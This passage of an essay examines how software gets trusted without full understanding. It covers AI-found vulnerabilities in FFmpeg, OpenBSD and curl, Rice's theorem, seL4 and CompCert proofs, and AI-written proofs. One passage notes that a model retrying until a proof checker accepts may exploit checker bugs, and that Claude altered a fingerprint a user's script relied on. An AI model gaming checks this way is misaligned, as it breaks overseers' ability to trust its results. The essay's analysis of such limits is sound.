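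When Anthropic published the report, however, none of these vulnerabilities had been fixed and made public. The company gave cryptographic fingerprints of two documents, which it promised to release after the makers had fixed the problems. Anyone will then be able to check that the documents existed in April. A fingerprint can't show whether the vulnerabilities are real, so outsiders had to take the company's word for the closed-source results. (Anthropic also reported many bugs in open-source software, some of which people could check.)

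Even if all of these vulnerabilities are confirmed, Anthropic's results would show only that the model can find bugs, not that it finds nearly all of them. The report doesn't give the number the model missed in the same binaries, which nobody could know without a complete list of their bugs. Anthropic claimed only that the reconstructed source was plausible, which is enough to suggest where to look.

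### Which costs have fallen?

Language models have made it much faster and easier to get a first explanation of an ordinary function. A novice can now ask a model which algorithm she is looking at, and the best models can explain a program of 26 functions in minutes. Lewis's script worked overnight through functions that would once have waited for one of a handful of experts. Elastic's tests showed that these gains are smaller when the author has obfuscated the program.

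Language models have reduced the work of checking an explanation of a program much less than the work of producing one, except where a computer can check it by comparing bytes or detecting a crash. An analyst who receives a fluent explanation of an unknown program still has to find out whether it is true. She can read the code herself if the program is short, but models are most useful for programs that are too long for her to read.

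Some of the work depends on what the analyst wants to know. If a program has n functions and each takes time c to read, reading them all once takes time cn. If she also has to consider whether any two functions affect each other, for example by changing the same piece of memory, there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs to check. That is 325 pairs for a program with 26 functions and about 4.5 million for one with 3,000. Most pairs in a well-organised program don't affect each other, so a good analyst can skip nearly all of them, but she first has to find out which ones she can skip.

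Tracing every path takes far more work, since each further independent two-way choice doubles the number of paths. Suppose a better model cuts the cost of each step to a tenth. For the same money, the analyst can read ten times as many functions, check every pair in a program with about three times as many functions, or trace every path through a program with about three more two-way choices.

Reducing the effort of reading code therefore helps a great deal with specific questions, where a good search can lead the analyst to the few functions that matter. It helps much less with showing that a program never does something, unless the analyst finds an argument that covers many paths at once. Language models may become good at finding such arguments, but the experiments here tested only whether they could explain programs, match code, classify files or find bugs.

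## Why do bugs survive for years in source code that anyone can read?

Some serious bugs in popular open-source software have lasted more than 20 years, even though anyone can download the source code, which has all the names, comments and structure that compilation removes. This suggests that the lack of names and comments isn't the main obstacle to understanding programs.

### The table in FFmpeg

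FFmpeg is an open-source library for reading and writing video, and nearly every large service that handles video relies on it. Researchers have fuzzed it so heavily that there are papers on how to do it. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a vulnerability that Anthropic's model still found in it. FFmpeg's developers have since fixed the vulnerability.

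The bug was in the code for H.264, a common video format. H.264 divides each frame into blocks of 16 by 16 pixels and groups the blocks into slices. When FFmpeg smooths the edges of a block, it sometimes needs pixels from the block next to it, but only if both belong to the same slice. It therefore keeps a table of which slice owns each block. A much simplified version looks like this:

```c
uint16_t owner[SIZE];              /* the slice that owns each block */
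int slice_num;                     /* the number of the current slice */

memset(owner, -1, sizeof owner);   /* nobody owns anything yet */

owner[block] = slice_num;          /* this slice owns this block */

if (owner[neighbour] == slice_num) /* same slice? */
    smooth_edge(block, neighbour);
```

The call to `memset` sets every bit in the table to one. Each 16-bit entry therefore starts at 65,535, which stands for "no owner". The slice counter has 32 bits and no upper limit.

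Suppose a frame has 65,536 slices, numbered from 0, so `slice_num` is 65,535 in the last one. A block at the left edge of the picture has no neighbour to its left, so the table entry for that position still holds 65,535. Because the two numbers match, FFmpeg treats a block that doesn't exist as part of the slice, writes outside the memory set aside for the picture, and crashes. Carlini and colleagues thought it would be hard for an attacker to do more than cause a crash.

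Each line is reasonable on its own. Filling a table with −1 is a standard habit in C, an `int` is the normal type for a counter, and the comparison asks the right question. But the program is correct only if

slice_num < 65,535

whenever it makes the comparison, and nothing in the code states or enforces this.

Real videos never broke the rule, because they use a handful of slices per frame. With one block per slice, 65,536 slices would fill a picture of 4,096 by 4,096 pixels. Fuzzers were unlikely to generate such a frame, because they typically favour inputs that reach new code, and a frame with 60,000 slices runs much the same code as a frame with six.

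FFmpeg's developers began using 65,535 to mean "no owner" in 2003, when they added H.264. A reorganisation of the code in 2010 turned this into a vulnerability, which every reviewer and fuzzer then missed for 16 years.

Mythos Preview also found a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The bug let an outsider crash a machine over the network. The code lacked a check that would have kept certain numbers fairly close together. This was usually harmless, but a comparison elsewhere gave the right answer only when those numbers were close.

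### What the code leaves out

The comparison `owner[neighbour] == slice_num` looks correct on its own, even to a careful reader. To see the bug, the reader has to know the table's initial values, the width of its entries and how high the counter can go, facts that may be in different files. She also has to imagine a video that nobody would make for any ordinary purpose.

The email filter could fail in the same way. The function `in_book` compares the sender with each address in the book using `strcmp`, which treats uppercase and lowercase letters as different. This works as long as the code that saves addresses converts them to lowercase, as the code that reads messages does. If a colleague later makes the harmless-looking change of saving addresses as the user typed them, mail from known senders can end up in the junk folder even though she never touched the filter.

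*The Secret Life of Software Vulnerabilities*, a large study of how vulnerabilities arise, found that introducing one took at least four separate changes on average. Most of those changes came from developers with a high workload, often during maintenance. Reviewers usually look at one change at a time, so a vulnerability spread across several changes is hard to catch.

Even a fix can introduce a bug. *Kernel bugs hide for 2 years on average. Some hide for 20* (Qu, 2026) traces one case in the Linux kernel. The kernel counts how many of its parts are using an object and frees the object's memory when the count reaches zero. In August 2006, a developer removed a line that lowered this count while fixing a different problem that made the kernel freeze. From then on, the kernel could count the same use twice but subtract it only once, in which case it never freed the memory. Developers added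 the missing check, a single comparison, in August 2025. To reproduce the fault, one of them had to run a particular test in a loop for about 20 minutes.

The Danish computer scientist Peter Naur offered a general explanation in his 1985 essay "Programming as Theory Building". He argued that programmers mainly produce a theory, meaning their own understanding of how the program relates to the world, why each part is the way it is, and how to change it sensibly. The source code and documentation record only some of this. His main example was a compiler that one group had written and another wanted to extend. The second group had the full source code, extensive documentation and advice from the first group. It still proposed additions that would have ruined the design, while the first group could see at once how to do the same thing simply.

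Analysts worked out in detail what Stuxnet did to the motors without any documentation, so Naur's conclusion that nobody can rebuild a program's theory from its text and documentation alone seems too strong. They had much more trouble with questions about intent, such as whether its developers had switched off the 417 attack on purpose. A careful reader can also work out FFmpeg's rule about slice numbers, since it follows from the code. But nobody had written the rule down, so a developer who reorganised the code in 2010 could easily have done so without knowing it existed.

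### Are many eyes enough?

In his 1997 essay "The Cathedral and the Bazaar", the programmer Eric Raymond gave the best-known argument that public code should have few lasting bugs: "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". He meant that if enough people test a program and work on it, almost every problem will soon be obvious to someone.

There is a simple calculation behind this. If each reader has a chance p of noticing a bug, and n people read the code independently, the chance that at least one of them notices it is

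1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each reader has a one in three chance of finding a bug, ten readers will find it 98 percent of the time. If the chance is one in a thousand, ten readers will find it only 1 percent of the time, and a thousand readers will still miss it more than a third of the time. Real readers do worse because they learned from similar books and tend to overlook similar things.

The usual counterexample is Heartbleed, which became public in April 2014. It was a bug in OpenSSL, the library that encrypted traffic for a large share of the world's websites. One computer could check that another was still connected by sending it a short message to repeat. The sender also stated the message's length, but OpenSSL didn't check the stated length against the actual one. An attacker could send a few bytes, claim to have sent 64 kilobytes, and get back whatever was next to the message in the server's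 memory, including any passwords.

Heartbleed was much shallower than the FFmpeg bug. The missing check belonged in one function, and a reader who questioned the length could have spotted it. A second developer reviewed the code before it was added, yet the bug lasted for over two years. OpenSSL had only one person working on it full-time. Jim Zemlin, who ran the Linux Foundation, said of this and similar bugs that the eyeballs "weren't really looking". Heartbleed shows that a program can be essential to the web and have hardly any readers. It doesn't refute Raymond, because his claim was about code with "enough" eyeballs.

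*How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* (Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues, 2022) studied 11 open-source projects. Vulnerabilities remained in the code for about four years on average, according to *Paper accepted at USENIX Security '22*, a summary from the researchers' university, TU Darmstadt. The average was about two years for Chromium, the basis of Google's browser, and about seven for OpenSSL. Google's money may explain some of that gap, but the projects also differ in age and in the kind of code they contain.

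Qu's figures for the Linux kernel cover 125,183 bugs of all kinds, up to January 2026. On average, a bug lasted 2.1 years before somebody fixed it, and the longest lasted 20.7 years. The median was only 0.7 years. If every bug had the same chance of discovery in each month, the share that survived for t years would be

e^(−t/2.1),

which gives a median of about 1.5 years and leaves 0.9 percent of bugs alive after ten years. In the real data, 4.2 percent lasted longer than ten years. Developers therefore find many bugs sooner than a constant rate would predict, and others far later. Bugs that depend on the exact timing of two events took 5.1 years on average. In the code for CAN, a network used in cars, the average was 4.2 years, compared with 1.4 for graphics. Raymond's claim fits the typical kernel bug fairly well and fails for a stubborn minority.

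These figures leave out bugs that nobody has found yet. They also cover only the roughly 28 percent of kernel fixes that have a tag naming the change that caused the bug. Qu reports that developers found 69 percent of the bugs from 2022 within a year, but none of those from 2010. This comparison exaggerates the improvement. Kernel developers only began to use the tag regularly around 2013, so quick fixes to bugs from 2010 are missing from the data. The figure for 2022 will also fall as people discover more bugs from that year.

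Experiments on code review suggest that reviewers often miss vulnerabilities even when they are paid to look. For *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Security Code Review* (2013), Edmundson, Holtkamp and colleagues hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities. None found all seven, and more experienced developers weren't reliably better. In ordinary reviews, many people may not be looking for vulnerabilities. Braz and Bacchelli (2022) asked developers which issues they focus on during code review, and only 9 mentioned security. Once the survey had brought it up, 111 said they always consider it.

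The Underhanded C Contest showed that programmers can deliberately make harmful code hard for reviewers to spot. It ran on and off from 2005 to 2015 and asked for short C programs that look innocent but do something harmful. The 2008 task was to write a program that blacks out part of an image but lets someone recover the hidden part later. The winner, John Meacham, chose an image format that stores the brightness of each pixel as ordinary digits. His program replaced every digit with a zero, so 7 became 0 and 231 became 000. Both display as black, but the number of zeros reveals roughly how bright each pixel had been. Nobody measured how many reviewers such programs would fool. The xz backdoor, however, got into released software through a public project, and was discovered because it slowed logins, before any reviewer noticed it.

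### A thousand runs over OpenBSD

Language models let people pay to have more code read. Carlini and colleagues put a program's source code on an isolated machine with Mythos Preview and asked the model to find a vulnerability. The model first rated each file from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain interesting bugs. Separate copies then examined different files, starting with the highest rated. Each copy read the code, guessed at a possible vulnerability and ran the program to test the guess. A final copy screened out reports that were wrong or trivial.

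About a thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 in total and found several dozen other issues besides the 27-year-old bug. The run that found the old bug cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run that would be. Several hundred runs on FFmpeg cost roughly $10,000.

The examples in their report are mostly memory errors like the one in FFmpeg, partly because these are easy to confirm. A checking tool stops the program as soon as it touches memory it shouldn't, so false reports rarely get through. Other kinds of vulnerability lack such a test, and they can be the majority. Daniel Stenberg leads development of curl, a data transfer tool that runs on phones, cars and servers. In *Actual curl rewrites in rust* (2026), he writes that the project confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026 up to November, and that a language that prevents memory errors would probably have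 avoided only 14 of them.

Anthropic also paid security contractors to check some of the model's reports by hand. In 89 percent of 198 reports, the contractors gave the bug exactly the severity that the model had given it, and in 98 percent they were within one level. Bruce Schneier and David Lie objected in Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* that this was a "highlight reel". Without the rate of false alarms in the model's unfiltered output, outsiders couldn't tell whether the published examples were typical. They added that the security company Aisle had reproduced many of the examples with smaller public models. (It is easier to recognise a bug that someone has already located than to find it in a whole operating system.)

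Anthropic (2026) has since reported that, by 2 November 2026, outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of the 37,966 possible vulnerabilities its models had found in open-source software, and judged 94.2 percent of those reviewed to be real. That answers part of the objection, but the figure includes bugs that somebody had already reported and bugs that the maintainers, the people in charge of a project, are unlikely to fix. Anthropic also prioritizes the bugs that look most serious, so the rate may be different for the five-sixths that no firm has reviewed.

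The model's severity ratings have held up less well. By the time of Anthropic's May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reviewers had checked 1,752 findings that the model rated high or critical. They confirmed 90.6 percent as real, but only 62.4 percent as high or critical. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) looked at findings that both the model and the maintainers had rated. The model rated 91.5 percent of them high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3 percent. Garrity works for a company that sells vulnerability data, but he took the ratings from Anthropic's public list.

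### What happened to the reports

Maintainers have fixed only a small share of these bugs. The figures for May come from Anthropic's update and from an Openwall mailing-list post (2026) that copied the company's public count.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible vulnerabilities found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
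| Known to be fixed | 97 | 629 |

The share of reported bugs with a known fix doubled from 6 to 12 percent. The two figures aren't perfectly comparable, because Anthropic removed many duplicates before the November count (*About this dashboard*, 2026). About 63 percent of the November reports went to maintainers without an outside check, so some may be wrong.

A low share of fixes doesn't mean that the other reports are false. Maintainers had acknowledged 3,635 of them by November, and many maintainers are volunteers. Some asked Anthropic to slow down to give them more time to write fixes. Stenberg (2026) reported in *curl up 2026 summary* that curl was receiving security reports at four to five times the 2024 rate, or more than one a day, and that their quality was higher than ever. A year earlier, his main complaint had been about worthless reports written by AI.

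Stenberg's experience with Mythos Preview was less dramatic than Anthropic's announcement. The report he received in May covered all 178,000 lines of curl's main code and listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of checking, curl's security team accepted one, which it rated as low severity. Three described behaviour that curl's documentation already mentions, and the last was an ordinary bug. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, Stenberg (2026) concluded that the excitement about the model had been "primarily marketing". But other AI tools had already led to 200 to 300 fixes in curl over the previous eight to ten months, so there were fewer easy bugs left to find.

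He was also clear that AI tools in general find far more flaws than older code analysers. One reason he gave is that they can detect when a comment describes one thing and the code does another. They can also point out where the code breaks the published rules for the protocols that curl uses. Both abilities partly address Naur's problem, since comments and published rules record some of what the code was meant to do, but neither helps with intentions that nobody recorded.

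### The same bugs as evidence for both sides

Someone who agrees with Byrnes could cite FFmpeg as strong support. Its source code was public, with names and comments, and capable people had good reason to look for bugs in it. They could see and edit every line, but they still couldn't say what the program would do with an unusual video. A neural network's weights have no names or comments, so on this reading, access to them is even less useful.

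Someone who agrees with Belrose can point out that finding the bug in 2026 required no new access. A better reader could find it in the same lines that had misled readers since 2003, and a single search cost about as much as a used car. Nobody could have found the bug this way if the code hadn't been available. If the same thing happens with neural networks, weights that mean little to researchers today could become readable with better tools.

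Both readings are fair, but they concern different things. The bugs' long survival is evidence about what people had understood by a certain date, while their discovery suggests that access to the code remains useful as readers improve. The FFmpeg bugs don't show how quickly readers of neural networks will improve.

The discoveries also do little to support claims that code is free of vulnerabilities, as curl's experience since May shows. After Mythos Preview found its single vulnerability, other people went looking, and the next release fixed 18, including one that was 25 years old, according to SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl*. In August, AISLE, the company that Schneier and Lie mentioned, reported six more after Stenberg had announced that scans by OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had found none. This account comes from AISLE, which sells such scans, but curl's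 maintainers accepted all six. In November, a scanning service run by Anthropic sent curl another 45 claimed vulnerabilities. As Stenberg reported in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, the maintainers confirmed five, all of low severity, and judged 36 to be ordinary bugs.

Unlike a formal proof, a clean scan therefore can't rule out a kind of bug. Stenberg (2026), in *Approaching zero bugs?*, suggests a rough way to tell whether a project is getting close to having no bugs. If tools had found nearly all the old vulnerabilities, newly reported ones should be recent mistakes, and their average age should drop towards zero. When he plotted the ages for curl in April, they hadn't started to fall.

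## How is software trusted and changed when nobody has read all of it?

Hardly any software has a formal proof that rules out a kind of bug for every input. People mostly trust programs because somebody tested them, years of use exposed the worst bugs, or the programs run where they can't do much damage. People also routinely change programs without knowing how most of the code works.

### What no method can decide

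Henry Gordon Rice showed in his 1951 doctoral dissertation that there is a permanent limit on what can be proved about programs. No method can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has a given behavioural property, unless all programs have that property or none do. A behavioural property depends only on what a program outputs for each input, not on how it is written.

The proof depends on an older result by Alan Turing. Suppose a program H could determine, for every program p and input x, whether p eventually stops when it runs on x. Someone could then write a program T that takes a program p, uses H to check whether p stops when given its own code, then runs forever if H outputs yes and stops if H outputs no. When T runs on its own code, H's output must be wrong, so no such H can exist.

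Now suppose that a program D could tell, for every email filter, whether it ever forwards the mailbox to a stranger. For any p and x, someone could build this filter:

```
Q(message):
    simulate p running on x, and ignore its output
    forward the mailbox to a stranger
```

Q reaches its last line only if p stops on x, so D's answer about Q would reveal whether p stops. Turing had shown that no program can always determine this. The same argument works for any other behavioural property if Q's last line is changed to match.

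The theorem does not rule out proofs about particular programs. *design implement and verify*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a function that adds a and b correctly only if a certain simulated machine never stops. Nobody building a calculator would write that function, since they need only one program that adds and a proof that it does so correctly. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, from CSER, a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, makes the same point against a paper that used computability theory to argue that nobody could contain a superintelligent AI.

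A checker can also get around the theorem by returning "don't know" for some programs. For example, it could approve only filters that contain no forwarding command, though it would then reject some harmless ones. Strictly speaking, the theorem doesn't apply to real computers, because their memory is finite. A checker could run a program until its memory returned to an earlier state, which would prove that it never stops. But a single kilobyte of memory has 2⁸¹⁹², or about 10²⁴⁶⁶, possible states, so this check could take too long to be practical.

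In her reply to Byrnes about the terabyte executable, Belrose cited Rice's theorem as an obstacle to proofs about binaries. She was right that no general method exists for such proofs. A proof about that particular executable might still exist, but nobody could count on finding it.

### Proving a kernel correct

A proof can cover endlessly many runs of a program without tracing each one. The usual tool is an invariant, a statement I about the program's memory that is true at the start and that every step preserves:

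I(s₀), and if I(s) and s → s′, then I(s′).

If both parts hold, I is true at every moment of every run. Trying to prove an invariant can also expose a mistake, as FFmpeg's old bug shows. The code was safe only while `slice_num` stayed below 65,535. That is true at the start, but anyone trying to prove that it stays true would have got stuck on the line that adds one to the counter, because nothing stops the counter at 65,534.

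The best-known proof of this kind concerns seL4, a microkernel (an operating-system core kept small by moving jobs such as running devices into ordinary programs). In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) describe writing a precise specification of what the kernel should do and proving that the C code never does anything the specification doesn't allow. People wrote the proof, and a program called Isabelle/HOL checked every step. Along the way, the team proved more than 150 invariants. One is that if a permission to reply to a thread exists, that thread must be waiting for a reply.

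The seL4 kernel has 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly. According to *Proof Statistics*, published by Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, the proof covered 7,500 lines of the C code and ran to 200,000 lines, or about 27 lines of proof for each verified line. Designing and writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years. The proof took about 20, including 9 spent on reusable tools and libraries. If proving curl's 178,000 lines took as much work per line as the other 11 person-years of the seL4 proof, it would take about 260 person-years. This estimate is rough, because Klein and colleagues expected a second kernel to need about half the effort, and curl's code may be easier or harder to reason about.

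Student projects and an attempt to move the kernel to another processor had exposed 16 defects in the C code before verification began in earnest. Verification exposed another 144, many of them simple typos. One resembled the bug in FFmpeg. A hardware component signals "no interrupt" with the value 0xFF, but one line of code checked for zero.

The seL4 project reports no functional defects in the verified code since 2009, despite continual testing and more than a decade of use. This is the project's own account, but it also acknowledges defects in every kind of code that the proofs didn't cover. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the parts whose correctness is assumed rather than proved, including the assembly code, the start-up code, the hardware, and any device that can write directly to memory. The proof that secrets don't leak also excludes timing, so information might still leak through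 how long an operation takes.

The specification may also leave out something important. If the email filter's specification only prohibited forwarding messages to anyone outside the address book, a filter that let strangers add themselves to the address book could still satisfy it. Klein and colleagues concede that their proof can't show that the specification describes what users want. Their specification is about a third as long as the C code and uses simpler concepts, so mistakes in it should at least be easier to spot.

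### Testing a compiler that came with a proof

CompCert is a C compiler whose main developer, Xavier Leroy, proved that its translation preserves a program's behaviour. *Agentic Verification of Software Systems* (2025) reports that the effort took 6 person-years and 100,000 lines of proof, eight times the length of the compiler.

In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues describe Csmith, a tool they built to generate random C programs that each have only one correct result. They compiled every program with several compilers and compared the results. If one compiler's version printed a different answer from the rest, that compiler was probably wrong. Over three years they reported more than 325 bugs to the developers of 11 compilers. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others.

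That includes CompCert, but its mistranslations came from parts outside the proof. Six bugs were in the unverified code that first reads the C program. Two more arose because the description of the processor left out a limit on the size of a number, and another tool in the chain caught the resulting bad instructions. After Leroy extended the proof to more of the compiler, Yang and colleagues tested the newest version for about six years of processor time without finding a mistranslation. In the other compilers, they kept finding bugs in the optimisation stage, which the proof covered in CompCert.

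This is good evidence that proofs about software have practical value. It also shows that the remaining bugs are likely to be in the code outside the proof and in the assumptions that connect the proof to the real world.

### Proofs written by language models

Most of the effort behind seL4 and CompCert went into experts writing proofs, and language models can now write some of those proofs. In *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 7 billion weights, small by current standards, on proofs from seL4. It proved 51.67 percent of 660 seL4 theorems excluded from its training. The best earlier result was 27.06 percent, though on a different set of theorems.

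A much larger model did better with harder material. In *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, Kan, Kan and Ertel (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.7 the lemmas (intermediate theorems) of Iris, a framework for proofs about programs whose parts run at the same time and share memory. The model wrote a proof, the proof checker Coq accepted or rejected it, and the model could try again up to 30 times. It proved all 4,257 lemmas in Iris's four core modules and 217 more about Rust's standard libraries. One of the harder lemmas can take an expert hours or days.

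However, people had already chosen the lemmas, stated them precisely and ordered them so that each could build on earlier ones. The human proofs have also been public for years, so some of them may have been in the model's training data. *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, an account by an expert at the verification company Galois, describes an earlier version of this division of labour, in which Claude completed many difficult proof steps but the expert still had to act as its "project manager".

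In one recent case, AI wrote the program as well as the proof. de Moura (2026), in *Lean*, reports that a general-purpose model rewrote zlib, a widely used C compression library, in Lean, a language for both programs and proofs that de Moura himself helped create. It then proved that

decompress(compress(d, level)) = d

for all data d smaller than one gibibyte (2³⁰ bytes) and every compression level. That is a useful theorem with clear limits. A program that left its input unchanged in both directions would satisfy it too, which is one reason why the rewritten library also had to pass zlib's tests. The theorem also doesn't say what happens to a file that `compress` didn't make, and an attacker would send exactly that kind of file.

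Someone then fuzzed the library. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a buffer overflow (a write past the end of a piece of memory) in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program needs. A post of the same title on jmason.ie (2026) quotes the overall result, which is that 105 million runs found two bugs and no memory errors in the library itself. Both bugs were outside what the proofs covered, so the proved part held, as it did with CompCert.

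Trust in a machine-checked proof depends on the checker. Kan and colleagues write that with a proof checker "trust is free", because the checker rejects anything wrong, but Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) showed a bogus proof, short enough for a screenshot, that Lean had marked as correct. The bug affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1. A checker is far smaller than the programs it is used to verify, so people can examine it much more thoroughly, but a model that keeps trying until the checker accepts a proof may also stumble on a flaw in the checker. Lewis had a similar problem when Claude changed the fingerprint his script relied on.

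So far, the cost of writing software has fallen further than the cost of proving it correct. *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (de Moura, 2026) describes a 100,000-line C compiler that Anthropic's agents wrote in two weeks for under $20,000. It could compile Linux, but nobody had proved it correct, and de Moura thought in February that AI could not yet do so.

### Can anyone secure an arbitrary program afterwards?

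Connor Leahy, who co-founded EleutherAI and later the AI safety company Conjecture, has argued that proofs like these depend on how people build the program. He suggested in an online comment, as a rule of thumb for any field, that people make complex artifacts secure by restricting how they build them rather than by securing them afterwards. He said that proving things about software can be fairly easy if it is written in a suitable language with good habits, but that anyone trying to prove even simple things about an arbitrary binary will have "a really, really bad time". He doubted that anyone could take 175 billion numbers produced by unknown methods and prove them safe.

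Leahy's example was the Collatz conjecture, which says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you will always reach 1. Nobody has proved this despite decades of effort, yet such a calculation could easily turn up in a messy program. His solution was to build only with methods that never produce such problems.

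Another commenter objected that mathematicians have proved a lot about the Collatz process, and Leahy agreed that he had worded his point too loosely. A further reply was that computers have checked the conjecture for every number up to 2⁷¹, so it holds for the 64-bit numbers that most programs use.

That reply is right about the starting numbers but not necessarily about the program. For example, n = 6,148,914,691,236,517,205 is odd, and 3n + 1 is exactly 2⁶⁴, which halves down to 1 in 64 steps. But 2⁶⁴ doesn't fit in 64 bits, so in ordinary unsigned arithmetic the result wraps around to 0, and halving 0 gives 0 forever. The program never reaches 1, although the conjecture is true for that number. A programmer could avoid the question by making the loop stop after a million steps, which is the kind of restriction Leahy had in mind.

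The history of seL4 mostly supports him. The designers wrote a prototype in Haskell, a language that makes side effects explicit, and let the kernel be interrupted only at a few points, partly to make the proof easier. They changed the C code 54 times purely to help with the proof. Likewise, the zlib project replaced the existing C library with a new one instead of proving anything about the original.

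seL4 also includes an exception to his rule. The kernel's developers compile it with GCC, which has not been proved correct and in which Csmith found many bugs. On some processors, an automatic tool then proves that the binary does what the C code specifies, so the developers can secure an artifact after an untrusted program has made it. This works because they compile with settings that the tool can handle. The tool also needs the C code to know what each part of the binary should do, so someone with only a stripped binary can't make the same comparison.

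### What tests catch and what they miss

For nearly all other software, people rely on tests. If a program fails with probability p in the situations it will meet, its chance of passing N tests chosen at random from those situations is (1 − p)ᴺ. This chance is below 5 percent when p is larger than about 3/N. So passing a thousand such tests gives reasonable confidence that the program fails less than about 0.3 percent of the time.

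Rare failures are much harder to rule out. Aircraft designers aim for fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of flight. To show this by testing alone, they would need about 3 billion hours without a failure, or some 340,000 years on one machine. But ten million computers running the same program reach a combined 3 billion hours in less than two weeks, so years of use by millions of people are a good reason to trust a program.

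But the formula applies only if the tests resemble the program's later use. An attacker chooses inputs that no ordinary user would send. Random login tests would not have exposed the xz backdoor, however many were run, and Volkswagen's engine software passed emissions tests because it could detect them.

Fuzzing avoids part of this problem by trying strange inputs. Google says its OSS-Fuzz service, which continuously fuzzes about a thousand open-source projects, had helped developers find and fix over 13,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 other bugs by May 2025. Yang and colleagues took only hours to find faults in commercial compilers that skilled teams had tested for years.

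The usual statistics are a poor guide to what such testing has missed. The test suite for GCC's C compiler ran about 75 percent of the compiler's lines. When Yang and colleagues added 10,000 random programs, that share rose by less than half a percentage point, even though random programs had exposed dozens of bugs that the suite had missed. Many bugs were in lines that the tests had run, but not with the values that triggered them. FFmpeg's bug was also of this kind.

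A particular fuzzer can also stop finding bugs in a program that still has them. In July 2019, John Regehr, one of Csmith's developers, ran a million Csmith tests overnight on the LLVM compiler and found no faults. Yet by 2020 YARPGen, a newer generator that Regehr had also helped develop, had found more than 220 bugs in GCC, LLVM and Intel's compiler by generating different kinds of programs. Csmith's clean result was therefore evidence about how LLVM handled the kinds of programs Csmith generates, but a poor guide to how it handled others.

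### Limiting what a program can do

People can also trust an unread program by restricting what it can access. Suppose the email filter's owner worries that it sends copies of her messages to a stranger. She could read the whole filter, or she could run it without permission to use the network, so that the operating system refuses every attempt to open a connection. She would then not need to know what the filter does with unusual messages, because she would be relying on the operating system to stop it from sending anything.

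A verified microkernel is valuable despite its small size. The security proofs for seL4 show that a program running on top of it can't change another program's data without permission, so proofs about some 10,000 lines of code can protect a system from millions of lines that nobody has verified.

The method works only for harm that a permission can prevent. The filter must be allowed to read messages and move them to the junk folder, so it can still hide an important one. A filter that checks the web for known scams also needs network access, which brings back the original worry.

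### Changing a program without understanding it

In her main reply to Byrnes, Belrose granted that making a terabyte binary do something new would take a lot of work, but said she could fine-tune a network with a trillion weights, meaning train it further on chosen examples, to do many different things. If she worried that the original network survived underneath and was still doing something unwanted, she could train a new network on examples generated by the fine-tuned one, though she admitted that this takes a lot of computing power. She thought such methods were enough for good-enough alignment.

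Byrnes replied that a box with knobs on it can still be a black box, but this settles only whether to call a network one. He also rejected the larger claim that a network's outputs and gradient are enough to make advanced AI safe. Software gives some evidence on whether people can safely rely on something they can adjust but don't understand.

Programmers can change even compiled software by hand. In November 2017 Microsoft fixed a vulnerability in Equation Editor, an old part of its Office software. The security company 0patch compared the old and new files and found the functions at the same addresses, which would be very unlikely if Microsoft had recompiled the program. It concluded that someone had edited the machine code directly and shortened existing instructions to make room for the missing checks. The fix worked, but researchers soon found other vulnerabilities in the same program,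 and in January 2018 Microsoft removed Equation Editor. A programmer could correct one fault without the source code, but this did little to show that the rest of the program was safe.

When developers have the source code, most fixes work the first time. In *How Do Fixes Become Bugs?* (2011), Zuoning Yin and colleagues examined fixes to released versions of Linux, FreeBSD, OpenSolaris and a commercial operating system, and found that at least 14.8 to 24.4 percent of the sampled fixes were wrong and affected users. Among fixes for bugs that depend on the timing of several events, 39 percent were wrong. About 43 percent of the bad fixes led to crashes, hangs, corrupted data or security problems. Developers who had never touched the files before made 27 percent of the bad fixes. This suggests that unfamiliarity with the code makes bad fixes more likely, although the evidence would be stronger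 with a comparison to the share of good fixes such developers made.

A failure rate of up to a quarter sounds bad, but it still lets repair succeed. If each attempt has a chance q of being wrong, and developers replace every wrong fix with another attempt, a bug needs on average

1 + q + q² + … = 1 / (1 − q)

attempts. For q between 0.148 and 0.244, that is only 1.2 to 1.3. The calculation assumes that somebody notices each bad fix and that everyone can recover from the damage in the meantime. The faulty Linux fix of 2006 lasted 19 years because nobody noticed it.

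On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that was noticed at once but hard to undo. The update was a new configuration file for its Falcon program, part of which runs inside the Windows kernel. The file contained a rule that used a 21st input, but Falcon's code supplied only 20. Earlier rules had accepted any value for the 21st input, so Falcon had never tried to read it. Both the tests and CrowdStrike's automatic check had missed the mismatch. When Falcon tried to read the missing input, it read past the end of the list and crashed Windows.

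CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that it had already crashed 8.5 million computers. Many couldn't stay running long enough to receive the correction, so people had to repair them by hand. CrowdStrike's engineers had written both the code and the rule, and they had all the source. But while the company normally released new versions of the program in stages, it didn't do this for files like this one. If a few thousand machines had received the file first, the same mistake would have been a minor incident.

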